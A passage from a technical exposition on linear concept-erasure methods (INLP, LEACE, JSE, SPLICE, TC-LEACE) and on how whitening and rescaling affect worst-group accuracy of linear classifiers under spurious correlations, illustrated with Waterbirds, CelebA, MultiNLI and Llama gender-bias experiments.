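One round of deletion is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. This happens in the earlier representation z = (c + s, s) even when all four groups are equally large. Deleting (0, 1), the direction that encodes the background s, leaves (c + s, 0). A probe can still predict the background correctly from c + s in three of the four groups, so the next round deletes that coordinate too, which also removes the information about the bird c.

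INLP has this trouble because it deletes the reading direction instead of the writing direction. The average z for water images minus the average for land images is (2, 2), which here is the writing direction. Deleting it once removes the background and keeps the bird. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this single projection on gender in word vectors. The projection prevented linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

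Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a representation linearly guards an attribute exactly when its average is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently when every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as the logistic loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every image's vector were replaced by the average for its background. If those averages are equal, the probe's loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess. The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, so a linear classifier may still predict the attribute correctly more often than a constant guess does.

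Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes z least in mean square. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of z and whiten the result, so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
2. Compute the covariance of the whitened vector with the attribute, and delete that direction with a perpendicular projection.
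3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

For an attribute with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, these steps combine into

$$
r(z)=z-a\,\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a},\qquad a=\operatorname{Cov}(z,s),
$$

where μ is the mean of z. The fraction is, up to a constant factor, the least-squares prediction of the attribute. LEACE thus estimates how much of the attribute each vector contains and subtracts that amount along a, which points in the direction of the difference between the two averages. It needs no iteration and deletes only one direction.

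### Probes that use the core feature

Both methods depend on data in which the attribute may be correlated with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this makes it unsafe to remove the attribute with a probe. They prove that a probe for the attribute can use the bird even when doing so doesn't make it more accurate.

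Their lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, and the spurious ones alone predict the attribute perfectly. The probe maximises its *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, as logistic regression eventually does on perfectly separable data. If the core feature also predicts the attribute among the examples nearest to the boundary, the probe still gives it some weight.

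To see why, let z = (c, t), where t measures how clearly an image shows water (positive) or land (negative). Most images have t = 1 or t = −1. In a few hard images t is only 0.2 or −0.2, and in all of these the bird matches the background. The weights (0, 1) and (0.37, 0.93) both classify every background correctly. The margin is 0.2 with the first set and 0.56 with the second, because the bird coordinate c increases the margin on the hard images. A maximum-margin probe therefore has the second set of weights.

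INLP would delete this slanted direction and leave only 0.93c − 0.37t. For an unusually clear picture of a waterbird on water, with t = 3, this equals −0.18, so the classifier labels the waterbird a landbird. The classifier originally ignored the background, but it now treats water as evidence of a landbird.

Kumar and colleagues use this lemma to prove that the first round mixes core and spurious features in a way that later projections can't undo. If the probe happens to use only the core feature, that round damages the core feature and leaves the spurious one intact. They also prove that each further round that finds a new direction shortens the vectors, and that enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

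In their experiments, they trained a classifier only on examples with one value of the spurious attribute, so it had no reason to use that attribute. They then froze this "clean" classifier and ran INLP on its representation, using data in which label and attribute agreed in a share κ of the examples. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's predictions. The same test could be applied to other removal methods.

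The test covered four text tasks. In MultiNLI, the attribute was the presence of negation words. Two tasks used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute. The fourth was artificial: the label was whether a sentence contained a number word, and the attribute was the sentence's length. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to chance accuracy for every κ except 0.5, where label and attribute are unrelated. Accuracy on the tweet tasks fell below 60%. On the artificial task it fell to 50% at every κ, and sooner when κ was higher, so correlation speeds up the damage but isn't its only cause.

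Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. On the artificial task with κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall at the 27th iteration. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

This test is severe because the classifier is frozen. INLP destroyed the direction this classifier uses, but a new classifier might have found the same information elsewhere in z. The test is still fair for *amnesic probing*, a common use of INLP in which researchers delete an attribute and treat any loss of accuracy as evidence that the model relied on it. Here, they would wrongly conclude that the clean classifiers relied on the deleted attribute, which those classifiers never used.

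Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with *adversarial removal*, which trains a representation so that a probe for the attribute fails. On MultiNLI it reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation words, and on the tweet tasks it made no significant difference. After removal, the probe's accuracy was still well above 50%, and it was higher for larger κ. This doesn't by itself show that removal failed, because the core feature predicts the attribute whenever the two are correlated.

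### A clean probe is not enough

This last point leads to a problem that a better probe can't fix. Let z = (c, s), where c is the bird and s is the background. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and their correlation is 0.8, so bird and background match in 90% of images. The features are already in separate coordinates, and the least-squares weights for predicting the background are (0, 1), which ignore the bird.

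INLP with this probe first deletes s and leaves (c, 0), which is the correct result. But c alone still predicts the background correctly in 90% of images, far better than a constant guess, so INLP continues and deletes c in the second round.

LEACE fails in another way. The covariance of z with s is a = (0.8, 1), since the bird has a covariance of 0.8 with the background. Guarding s means deleting that direction, and the formula gives

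$$
r(z)=(c,\,s)-s\,(0.8,\,1)=(c-0.8s,\;0).
$$

| Group | Share of images | c | s | c − 0.8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 45% | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| waterbird on land | 5% | +1 | −1 | +1.8 |
| landbird on water | 5% | −1 | +1 | −1.8 |
| landbird on land | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average of c − 0.8s over water images is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average over land images is also 0. As LEACE guarantees, no linear probe can now predict the background in this data with a lower logistic loss than a constant guess. But a linear probe can still predict it with 90% accuracy, because the sign of c − 0.8s matches the bird in all four groups and therefore the background in 90% of images. The background feature s also still affects the score, with its sign reversed, since a waterbird scores 0.2 on water and 1.8 on land.

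A bird classifier that used this sign would be perfect without noise, but real representations are noisy. If each coordinate of z has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4, a classifier that uses c − 0.8s gets almost every minority image right but only about 65% of majority images. A classifier that uses the first coordinate of the original z gets about 99% of images right in every group.

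The guarantee on the loss also fails when the label and attribute are no longer correlated, as with the label part c − 0.84s in the autoencoder example. If the four groups are equally large at test time, c − 0.8s averages −0.8 for water images and +0.8 for land images. A threshold on it predicts the background with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

The same procedure works when the groups are balanced in the data used to fit the eraser. The covariance of z with s is then (0, 1), so LEACE deletes the second coordinate and leaves c. Linearly guarding an attribute is therefore equivalent to removing the feature behind it only when label and attribute are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, even a perfect copy of the bird feature has different averages for water and land images, so an eraser that must equalise those averages has to distort the bird feature or cancel it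 with some of the background feature.

### Joint Subspace Estimation

One remedy is to look for the bird and the background together, so that each direction goes to the feature it predicts better. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, by Floris Holstege and three co-authors, does this with pairs of logistic regressions. The method, JSE, chooses weights for the background and the bird that minimise

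$$
\mathrm{CE}_{\text{background}}(w_s\cdot z+b_s)+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{bird}}(w_c\cdot z+b_c)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_s\cdot w_c=0 .
$$

Each feature may need several directions, so JSE repeats this fit in two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, fit a pair, delete the bird direction from a working copy of z, and fit a new pair. Stop when the newest bird direction fails a test. The working copy should then contain little information about the bird.
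2. In the outer loop, take the background direction from the last fit. If it passes the tests, add it to the spurious subspace, delete it from z, and go back to the inner loop. If it fails, stop.

A background direction must predict the background significantly better than a constant guess does, and significantly better than it predicts the bird. A bird direction must pass the same two tests with bird and background swapped. Both tests compare cross-entropies on validation images and weight the four groups equally, regardless of size.

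INLP uses only the comparison with a constant guess. In the example with correlation 0.8, c passes that comparison, so INLP deletes it. When the groups are weighted equally, c predicts the bird perfectly but the background no better than chance, so JSE assigns it to the bird and keeps it.

Holstege's team tested JSE on artificial data, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 for images and a fine-tuned BERT for text. The artificial vectors have 20 coordinates, one core and one spurious. For MultiNLI, the spurious attribute was two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The team varied the correlation in the training data, deleted the spurious directions, fitted a new linear classifier and tested it on data without the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the two artificial features have a correlation of 0.8 and when label and attribute match in 90% of the real training examples.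 The last row is a linear classifier fitted to the unaltered representation with group-balanced sampling.

| Method | Artificial | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.0 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 48.6 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| LEACE | 54.0 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 81.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 75.0 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 68.8 |

On Waterbirds, LEACE made the worst group 11 points worse than no removal at all. The accuracies for the separate groups show why.

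| Method | Landbird on land (majority) | Waterbird on water (majority) | Landbird on water (minority) | Waterbird on land (minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 98.4 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 92.7 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 78.6 | 91.1 | 95.4 |
| JSE | 91.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

After INLP or LEACE, the classifier does best on the rarest combinations and worst on the most common ones, as expected from c − 0.8s. The artificial data matches the example even more closely: at a correlation of 0.8, LEACE left accuracies of about 55% in the majority groups and 92% in the minority groups. Information about the spurious feature also remained in the vectors after LEACE, although LEACE equalises the average vectors for the two values of the spurious label.

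The correlation is responsible for the differences between the methods, which nearly vanish without it. When half of the Waterbirds training images had a matching background, the worst-group accuracies of the first four methods were all between 87.3% and 87.6%. On the artificial data, INLP did worse with larger samples, probably because it then detected more reliably that the core feature predicts the spurious label.

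JSE also did well in the test with clean classifiers. It was the only removal method that did not reduce accuracy when applied to a BERT trained only on sentences without the exclamation marks.

#### Where JSE falls short

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 67.6% for LEACE and 63.4% for JSE, although their average accuracies were almost equal. JSE made most of its errors in the minority groups, which suggests it removed too little of the spurious feature, while LEACE made most of its errors in the majority groups and probably overcorrected. Holstege's team suspects that fine-tuning made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation. If so, the features were less separable in BERT's representation than in ResNet-50's, not just harder to find.

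JSE needs both the label and the attribute of each training example, and someone who has both can balance the groups instead. On Waterbirds, the two approaches did equally well when label and attribute matched in 90% of examples. When they matched in 95%, as in the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell to 83.3% with JSE and 86.4% with group-balanced sampling. JSE was clearly better only on the artificial data, where the labels are noisy versions of the features, so balancing the labels leaves some correlation between the features. For worst-group accuracy, deleting the spurious subspace therefore has little advantage over a well-balanced linear classifier, but it does leave the rest of z available for other uses.

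The perpendicularity requirement is another possible weakness, but a suitable perpendicular pair can exist even when the writing directions aren't perpendicular. In the earlier example z = (c + s, s), the writing directions meet at 45 degrees. The weights (1, −1) give c, the bird feature. The perpendicular weights (1, 1) give c + 2s, whose sign always matches the background. Removing the (1, 1) direction therefore leaves only the bird feature.

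However, other perpendicular pairs of weights classify equally well. The weights (2, −1) give 2c + s for the bird, and (1, 2) give c + 3s for the background. Both scores always have the right sign, but deleting the direction (1, 2) leaves some of the background in the bird score. If the weights have to stay small, correlated data can favour this pair, because adding s makes the bird classifier more confident about majority images.

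Holstege's team tested JSE on artificial data in which the core and spurious labels depended on directions 75 degrees apart. JSE removed a little of the core feature and left a little of the spurious one. Accuracy after JSE was slightly lower than with perpendicular directions, but still higher than after the other removal methods. Features at much smaller angles would be a harder test.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

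JSE gives up linear guardedness in order to keep the core feature. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to keep both. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the matrix P that changes z least in mean square while meeting two constraints:

$$
P\operatorname{Cov}(z,s)=0,\qquad P\operatorname{Cov}(z,y)=\operatorname{Cov}(z,y),
$$

where y is the label. The kernel constraint, on the left, is the one LEACE satisfies and guarantees linear guardedness. The range constraint, on the right, requires P to leave the covariance with the label unchanged. The two are compatible as long as the two covariances don't point in the same direction. The solution is

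$$
P=W^{+}V(U^{\top}V)^{-1}U^{\top}W .
$$

Here W whitens z and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span every direction in whitened space that is orthogonal to the whitened covariance with s. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with y and every direction orthogonal to both covariances. LEACE uses an orthogonal projection in whitened space, while SPLICE uses an oblique one to preserve the covariance with the label.

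In the example with correlation 0.8, the covariance with the label is (1, 0.8). SPLICE has to delete (0.8, 1) and keep (1, 0.8), which gives

$$
Pz=\frac{c-0.8s}{0.36}\,(1,\;0.8).
$$

This is the same combination, c − 0.8s, that remained after LEACE. SPLICE only scales it up until its covariance with the label returns to its original value. The first coordinate is 0.56 in size for majority images and 5 for minority images, so the ratio is still one to nine. The mean squared change to z is almost three times as large as with LEACE.

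SPLICE therefore doesn't separate the two features any better than LEACE does. An unpenalised classifier fitted after the projection makes the same predictions with either method, but stretching can help a classifier that has a penalty on large weights or isn't retrained after the projection.

The experiments fit this account. Holsteg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, then removed gender. When profession and gender matched in 90% of the training examples, LEACE reduced the squared length of the covariance with profession to 7% of its original value, close to the 8% in the example. SPLICE preserved all of the covariance. A penalised classifier fitted after SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than one fitted after LEACE, and the difference grew with the correlation between profession and gender.

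On the complete dataset, with 28 professions and its natural correlations, the lead disappeared, and both methods reached 81.6% accuracy after retraining. Erasing gender only slightly narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession, from 14.2 points to 13.1 with LEACE and 13.3 with SPLICE.

They also applied the methods to Llama language models, without retraining them. Each prompt began with a profession, as in "The plumber wanted that", and they measured how much more likely the model was to continue with "he" than with "she". Every profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the stereotypical gender information and keep the factual information. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by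 one unit, so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. In the two Llama 2 models it overshot, making that effect stronger than it had been originally. It raised the factor to 78 when applied to the last nine layers of the 7B model. The stereotype factors all fell slightly below 1, so a more "male" stereotype now made "he" a little less likely. This also follows from the example, because the scores were uncorrelated in the test prompts, and the erased feature should then reappear with its sign reversed.

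The stretching is visible when SPLICE is applied to CelebA pixels. When Holsteg and colleagues used it to remove smiling and preserve glasses, it darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them. They acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps. On a test of pronoun resolution with the 7B model, SPLICE did worse as they applied it to more layers.

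### Erasing within each class

No eraser can avoid this conflict by preserving more, because linear guardedness itself asks for the wrong thing. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this. A clean representation of the bird should have the same average for waterbirds on water and on land, and likewise for landbirds. Call those averages m_w for waterbirds and m_l for landbirds. Averaging over all water images and over all land images then gives

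$$
\text{mean}_{\text{water}}-\text{mean}_{\text{land}}=\beta\,(m_w-m_l),
$$

where β is the share of waterbirds among water images minus their share among land images. Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the left side to be zero. If β isn't zero, m_w must equal m_l, and then the representation linearly guards the bird type too. A representation that keeps any linear information about the label therefore can't guard the attribute both within each class and across the whole dataset.

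This also shows why a probe's overall accuracy is a poor check on whether removal has worked. In the Waterbirds training set β is 0.84, so a perfectly clean feature that encodes only bird type would score 0.92 at ranking a random water image above a random land image, where chance is 0.5. After LEACE, an optimally fitted linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure, even if the background is still readable within each class.

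He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages only within each class. In the example with correlation 0.8, moving a bird of either type from land to water changes z by (0, 2). TC-LEACE deletes that direction and leaves c. LEACE gives the same result only when the groups are balanced.

In tests on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four vision models, the unwanted attribute was still detectable within classes after LEACE on all four models, and the overall check missed more of this as the correlation grew. Another test used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat the condition, so the tube is a typical spurious feature. TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and the tube remained about as hard to detect within each class as after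 LEACE. This work is aimed at privacy, so it doesn't settle how much TC-LEACE would improve worst-group accuracy.

Erasing within classes avoids the conflict but needs examples that break the correlation. In the Waterbirds training set, the average for waterbirds on land comes from only 56 images. Suppose each of ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates has a variance of 1 within a group. The sampling error in the difference between the two waterbird averages then has a typical length of about 6, the same length as a true difference of 0.14 in every coordinate. The background may well change z by more than that, but the effect of a weak spurious feature could be too small to distinguish from this error. If label and attribute matched in every image, the groups that break the correlation would have no images to average, and the labels could not be used to distinguish the two features.

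A researcher without group labels can delete the class information instead of the spurious part. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) does this to CLIP's image vectors, so that a classifier trained on what remains has to rely on spurious features. In the example, deleting the bird's coordinate leaves s. A classifier that uses s to predict the bird is right on 90% of images, and the images it gets wrong are exactly those in the minority groups.

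## Why a linear map can help a classifier that is already linear

Much of the evidence for separation comes from experiments that multiply z by a matrix, fit a linear classifier to the result and find a higher worst-group accuracy. That gain is puzzling, because for any matrix A and weights w,

$$
w\cdot(Az)=(A^{\top}w)\cdot z .
$$

A linear classifier on the transformed vector is therefore also a linear classifier on the original one, with weights Aᵀw. The matrix adds no new classifiers, so it can only change which linear classifier the fitting procedure returns.

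### When the map makes no difference

Suppose that A is invertible and that the loss has no penalty on the weights. The loss then depends on w only through the totals w·z for the training images. Fitting weights u to Az gives the totals (Aᵀu)·z, and because A is invertible, Aᵀu can equal any set of weights. Both fits therefore search the same set of classifiers with the same loss. If a single w* minimises the loss on z, the fit on Az must end at

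$$
u^{*}=(A^{-1})^{\top}w^{*},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad u^{*}\cdot Az=w^{*}\cdot z
$$

for every image, including new ones. Under these conditions even a perfect separating matrix would leave worst-group accuracy exactly where it was, as long as the classifier receives all the parts.

A matrix that deletes directions isn't invertible, but Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved a similar result for projections. When two projections delete the same subspace (their kernel) but leave different subspaces unchanged (their ranges), classifiers refitted after each projection make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimiser and no penalty.

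The proof reduces this to the invertible case. Two images have the same vector after the first projection exactly when the difference between their original vectors lies in the kernel, and the same is true of the second projection. Each vector in one range therefore corresponds to exactly one vector in the other. This correspondence is linear and invertible, so the argument above applies.

The theorem covers LEACE and SPLICE because they delete the same subspace, even though they treat the rest of z differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters name two exceptions. The first is a penalty on the weights, because the two projections need weights of different sizes to produce the same totals. The second is a classifier that isn't refitted after the projection, because its weights can't adjust. When they refitted the classifier on the biographies data with several fixed penalties, the difference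 between SPLICE and LEACE disappeared as the penalty approached zero.

Given these results, a linear map can affect a linear classifier in two ways. It can delete directions, which rules out classifiers that depend on them. It can also rescale directions, which changes how large the weights must be and so affects any fit that favours small weights. A rotation does neither and preserves the length of w, so even a classifier with an ℓ2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) makes the same predictions after a rotation. With DFR's ℓ1 penalty, a rotation can change the predictions, because the sum of absolute weights depends on the axes.

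If someone uses group labels, such as background labels, to choose which directions a matrix shrinks or deletes, a classifier later fitted to biased data benefits from those labels, even though its own loss doesn't include them.

### When no best classifier exists

The theorem requires a unique minimiser, which excludes the important case of *linearly separable* training data, where some weights classify every training image correctly. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

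Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what gradient descent does in this situation. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

$$
\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot z_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training image } i .
$$

An image with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. As the weights grow, the images with the smallest margins dominate the gradient and determine the boundary.

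Rotating z doesn't change this classifier's predictions, because rotation preserves lengths. Duplicating an image doesn't change them either, because it only repeats a constraint. Multiplying a coordinate by five does change them, because one fifth of the old weight on that coordinate now gives the same score and adds only 1/25 as much to the squared length of w.

Convergence to this limit is very slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. Other optimisers can converge to a different limit. Adam, for instance, did not converge to the maximum-margin direction in their example.

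Margins are only a rough guide to how classifiers behave in practice. Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers had not reached the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. They also found that the correlation between each group's smallest margin in the retraining data and its test accuracy was about 0.28 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

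### Why repeating rare images may not help

If duplicates don't affect the limit, giving rare examples more weight shouldn't either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on networks that classified images as cats or dogs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images the networks labelled "dog" no longer clearly depended on them. An ℓ2 penalty restored part of the effect.

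Later work supports this with qualifications. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that for linear classifiers on separable data, weights change neither the limit of training nor the 1/log t rate of convergence. They can still speed up training if they are larger for images with small margins. If part of the data is not separable, the weights do affect the solution on that part. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that on separable data, the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the weights after 10,000 passes, as one would expect from such slow convergence.

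Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, argue that the data for retraining a last layer is often not separable, and that weighting works there if the weights are large enough. They studied two classes with Gaussian features and a squared loss. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

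$$
\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.
$$

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual choice. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalise the errors. In this model, the best weighting also beats discarding examples from the larger class, because it uses all the data.

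The Waterbirds training set is very likely separable, because a linear classifier with 2,048 weights can typically fit even random labels on about 4,000 points, and bird type is much easier to predict. If it is, the earlier explanation of why upsampling works worse than discarding images applies. Discarding images, unlike repeating them, removes constraints and can move the boundary.

Weighting might fail even if the data isn't quite separable. The smallest group is 1.2% of the training set, and δ is 0.43. If Stromberg and colleagues' condition carried over from two classes to four groups, δ would have to be below 0.024 for weighting to work.

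### A possible explanation for the autoencoder's extra six points

Darbinyan and colleagues gained six points by fitting a classifier to the full encoding instead of z. The invariance argument implies that this gain can't happen if the encoder is invertible and the fit reaches a unique minimum, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

Their own guess is that the encoder lost some information, which happened to include part of the spurious feature. This is possible because the training loss encourages accurate reconstruction but doesn't require it.

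The other explanation is that the linear map helps by rescaling the coordinates, but this is an inference that nobody has tested. Darbinyan and colleagues used logistic regression without a penalty, and its loss has no minimum when the data are separable. They fitted it with L-BFGS, a faster method related to gradient descent. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues doesn't directly apply to L-BFGS. But as with gradient descent, rescaling the coordinates changes the steps L-BFGS takes, so the classifier it stops at can depend on scale.

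The encoder's training could easily have rescaled its features in a helpful way. A linear classifier can use the background to classify most images and fit the few minority images using small quirks of individual pictures. If the encoder enlarges the direction that encodes the bird and shrinks the directions that encode these quirks, the classifier can rely on the bird with smaller weights.

This account would also explain how upsampling could help. Repeating minority images might do little for an unpenalised classifier trained to convergence, but the encoder is trained with other loss terms and for a limited time. The repeated images can change how it scales each direction, which affects the final classifier.

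When Darbinyan and colleagues fitted the classifier to data with balanced backgrounds, the advantage disappeared. Worst-group accuracy was 82.9% on z and 81.1% on the full encoding, a difference smaller than the spreads of 3.9 and 5.0. Both explanations predict this, because the background is no longer a shortcut in such data. But Darbinyan and colleagues report the unexplained gain only for ResNet-50. RegNetY has more coordinates than there are training images, so its data is almost certainly separable, and scale should matter there too. Either its encoder happened to rescale the directions less helpfully, or scale isn't the main cause.

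### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues studied the effect of scale directly. Whitening rotates z to its principal directions and divides each by its standard deviation. It deletes nothing with any variance and uses no labels. If λₖ is the variance along direction k, and vₖ is the weight on that direction after whitening, the squared length of the original weights is

$$
\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.
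$$

Both the maximum-margin classifier and an ℓ2 penalty favour a small value of this sum, and therefore directions with high variance. Whitening removes that preference.

Suppose z = (c, 5s), so the bird coordinate has variance 1 and the background coordinate has variance 25. A weight of 0.2 on the background changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the bird, but the squared weights are 0.04 and 1. A penalty on squared weights is therefore 25 times smaller for a classifier that relies on the background.

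This example shows the effect on a classifier when bird and background match in 90% of images. The classifier's weights minimise the mean squared error in predicting c plus the squared length of the weights. We use squared error to keep the arithmetic simple. Standardising (second row) scales each coordinate to variance 1 but does not remove the correlation between coordinates.

| Preparation of z | Score | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
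|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28c + 0.56s | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| standardised | 0.40c + 0.24s | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| whitened | 0.50c | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without preparation, the classifier misclassifies both minority groups, even though z encodes the bird perfectly. After whitening, it does not use the background. All three versions of z contain the same information, and without the penalty all three fits would give the score c.

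The penalty on whitened data equals the variance of the score, which gives another way to see why whitening helps. The penalty therefore discourages scores larger than they need to be. The scores c and 2c + s both give every image a margin of at least 1, but 2c + s gives majority images a margin of 3. If bird and background match in 95% of images, the mean square of 2c + s is 8.6, compared with 1 for c.

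#### The theorem for artificial data

In the two-coordinate example, the problem comes from the explicit penalty, but Holstege and colleagues show that it can also arise without one. Their artificial vectors contain a bird coordinate, a background coordinate five times as large, and many coordinates of pure noise. Bird and background match in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. With enough noise coordinates, an ordinary classifier can use the background to classify the majority and the noise to memorise the roughly 100 exceptions. It then fails on new examples where bird and background don't match.

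Whitening made worst-group accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still helped a great deal when there were more. The theorem covers the second case. As the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow in a fixed ratio, the contributions of bird and background to the maximum-margin score approach

$$
\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},
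$$

where ρ is the correlation between bird and background and σ² is the variance of the noise on each feature. The background's larger scale no longer matters. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, as in the simulation, the contributions are 0.97 and 0.02.

The noise coordinates also keep some weight, which adds random variation to a new example's score. The theorem implies that this variation has a variance of about 0.01/(ψ − 1) in this simulation, where ψ is the number of noise coordinates per example. The standard deviation is 0.22 at ψ = 1.2, but about 1 at ψ = 1.01, as large as the signal from the bird. Whitening inflates directions that barely vary, and these are most harmful when there are about as many coordinates as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a *shrinkage* estimate of the covariance, which makes the estimated variances less extreme.

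#### Results on real data

They fine-tuned each network on its biased task, then fitted an ℓ2-penalized logistic regression to its representation. They chose the penalty's strength without group labels, using validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 13.5 percentage points. The gain was also significant on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with two newer networks: a vision transformer pretrained with DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and the language model DeBERTa-v3.

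As the theory predicts, the ordinary classifiers relied mostly on high-variance directions, and those fitted after whitening relied on directions with much lower variance. The results for standardising fit the theory less well. Standardising also shifted the classifier toward lower-variance directions, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.6 points lower than with whitening, and so about 10 points lower than with no preparation. Relying less on high-variance directions is evidently not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. Standardising may have enlarged some coordinates that respond to the background or to noise, though Holstege and colleagues don't test this.

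Whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds, but it might help less with the standard validation set. The validation set in this experiment contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample had 52 images, about a tenth of the usual number. With so few images to fit 2,048 weights, the penalty strongly influences the fitted classifier.

#### When whitening fails

Whitening needs no attribute labels because the covariance of z depends only on the images. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a bird from a background. It relies on the assumption that spurious features vary more than core ones. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the assumption may not hold for the negation words in MultiNLI, which may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. If the core feature has the higher variance, the classifier's usual bias toward high-variance directions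 is useful, and whitening removes it.

Whitening also doesn't help if the background is easier to read than the bird. The theorem assumes equal noise on both features. If the noise standard deviation is instead 1 on the bird and 0.1 on the background, the calculation in the theorem's proof gives a contribution of 0.27 from the bird and 0.58 from the background. The classifier would then get most minority images wrong even after whitening, because the background is the better predictor in the biased data.

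### What a gain in worst-group accuracy proves

If applying a linear map to z improves the classifier, then z already allowed a better linear classifier than the one fitted to it directly. The improvement doesn't prove that the map separated the features. Whitening gained 13.5 points on Waterbirds, yet an unpenalised probe with a unique solution would predict the background from the whitened vector exactly as well as from z. A lack of improvement doesn't show that separation failed either, because a map can separate the features perfectly and leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

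Darbinyan and colleagues dropped the spurious part and the residual, which is more informative, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of deleting directions from the effect of changing the scale. Whitening both z and the label part before fitting the classifiers would remove the difference in scale. An ℓ2 penalty would then equal the variance of the score in both cases, so the two fits would differ only in which directions they could use. If the label part still did better, the gain would have to come from omitting the directions that the encoder left out of it.
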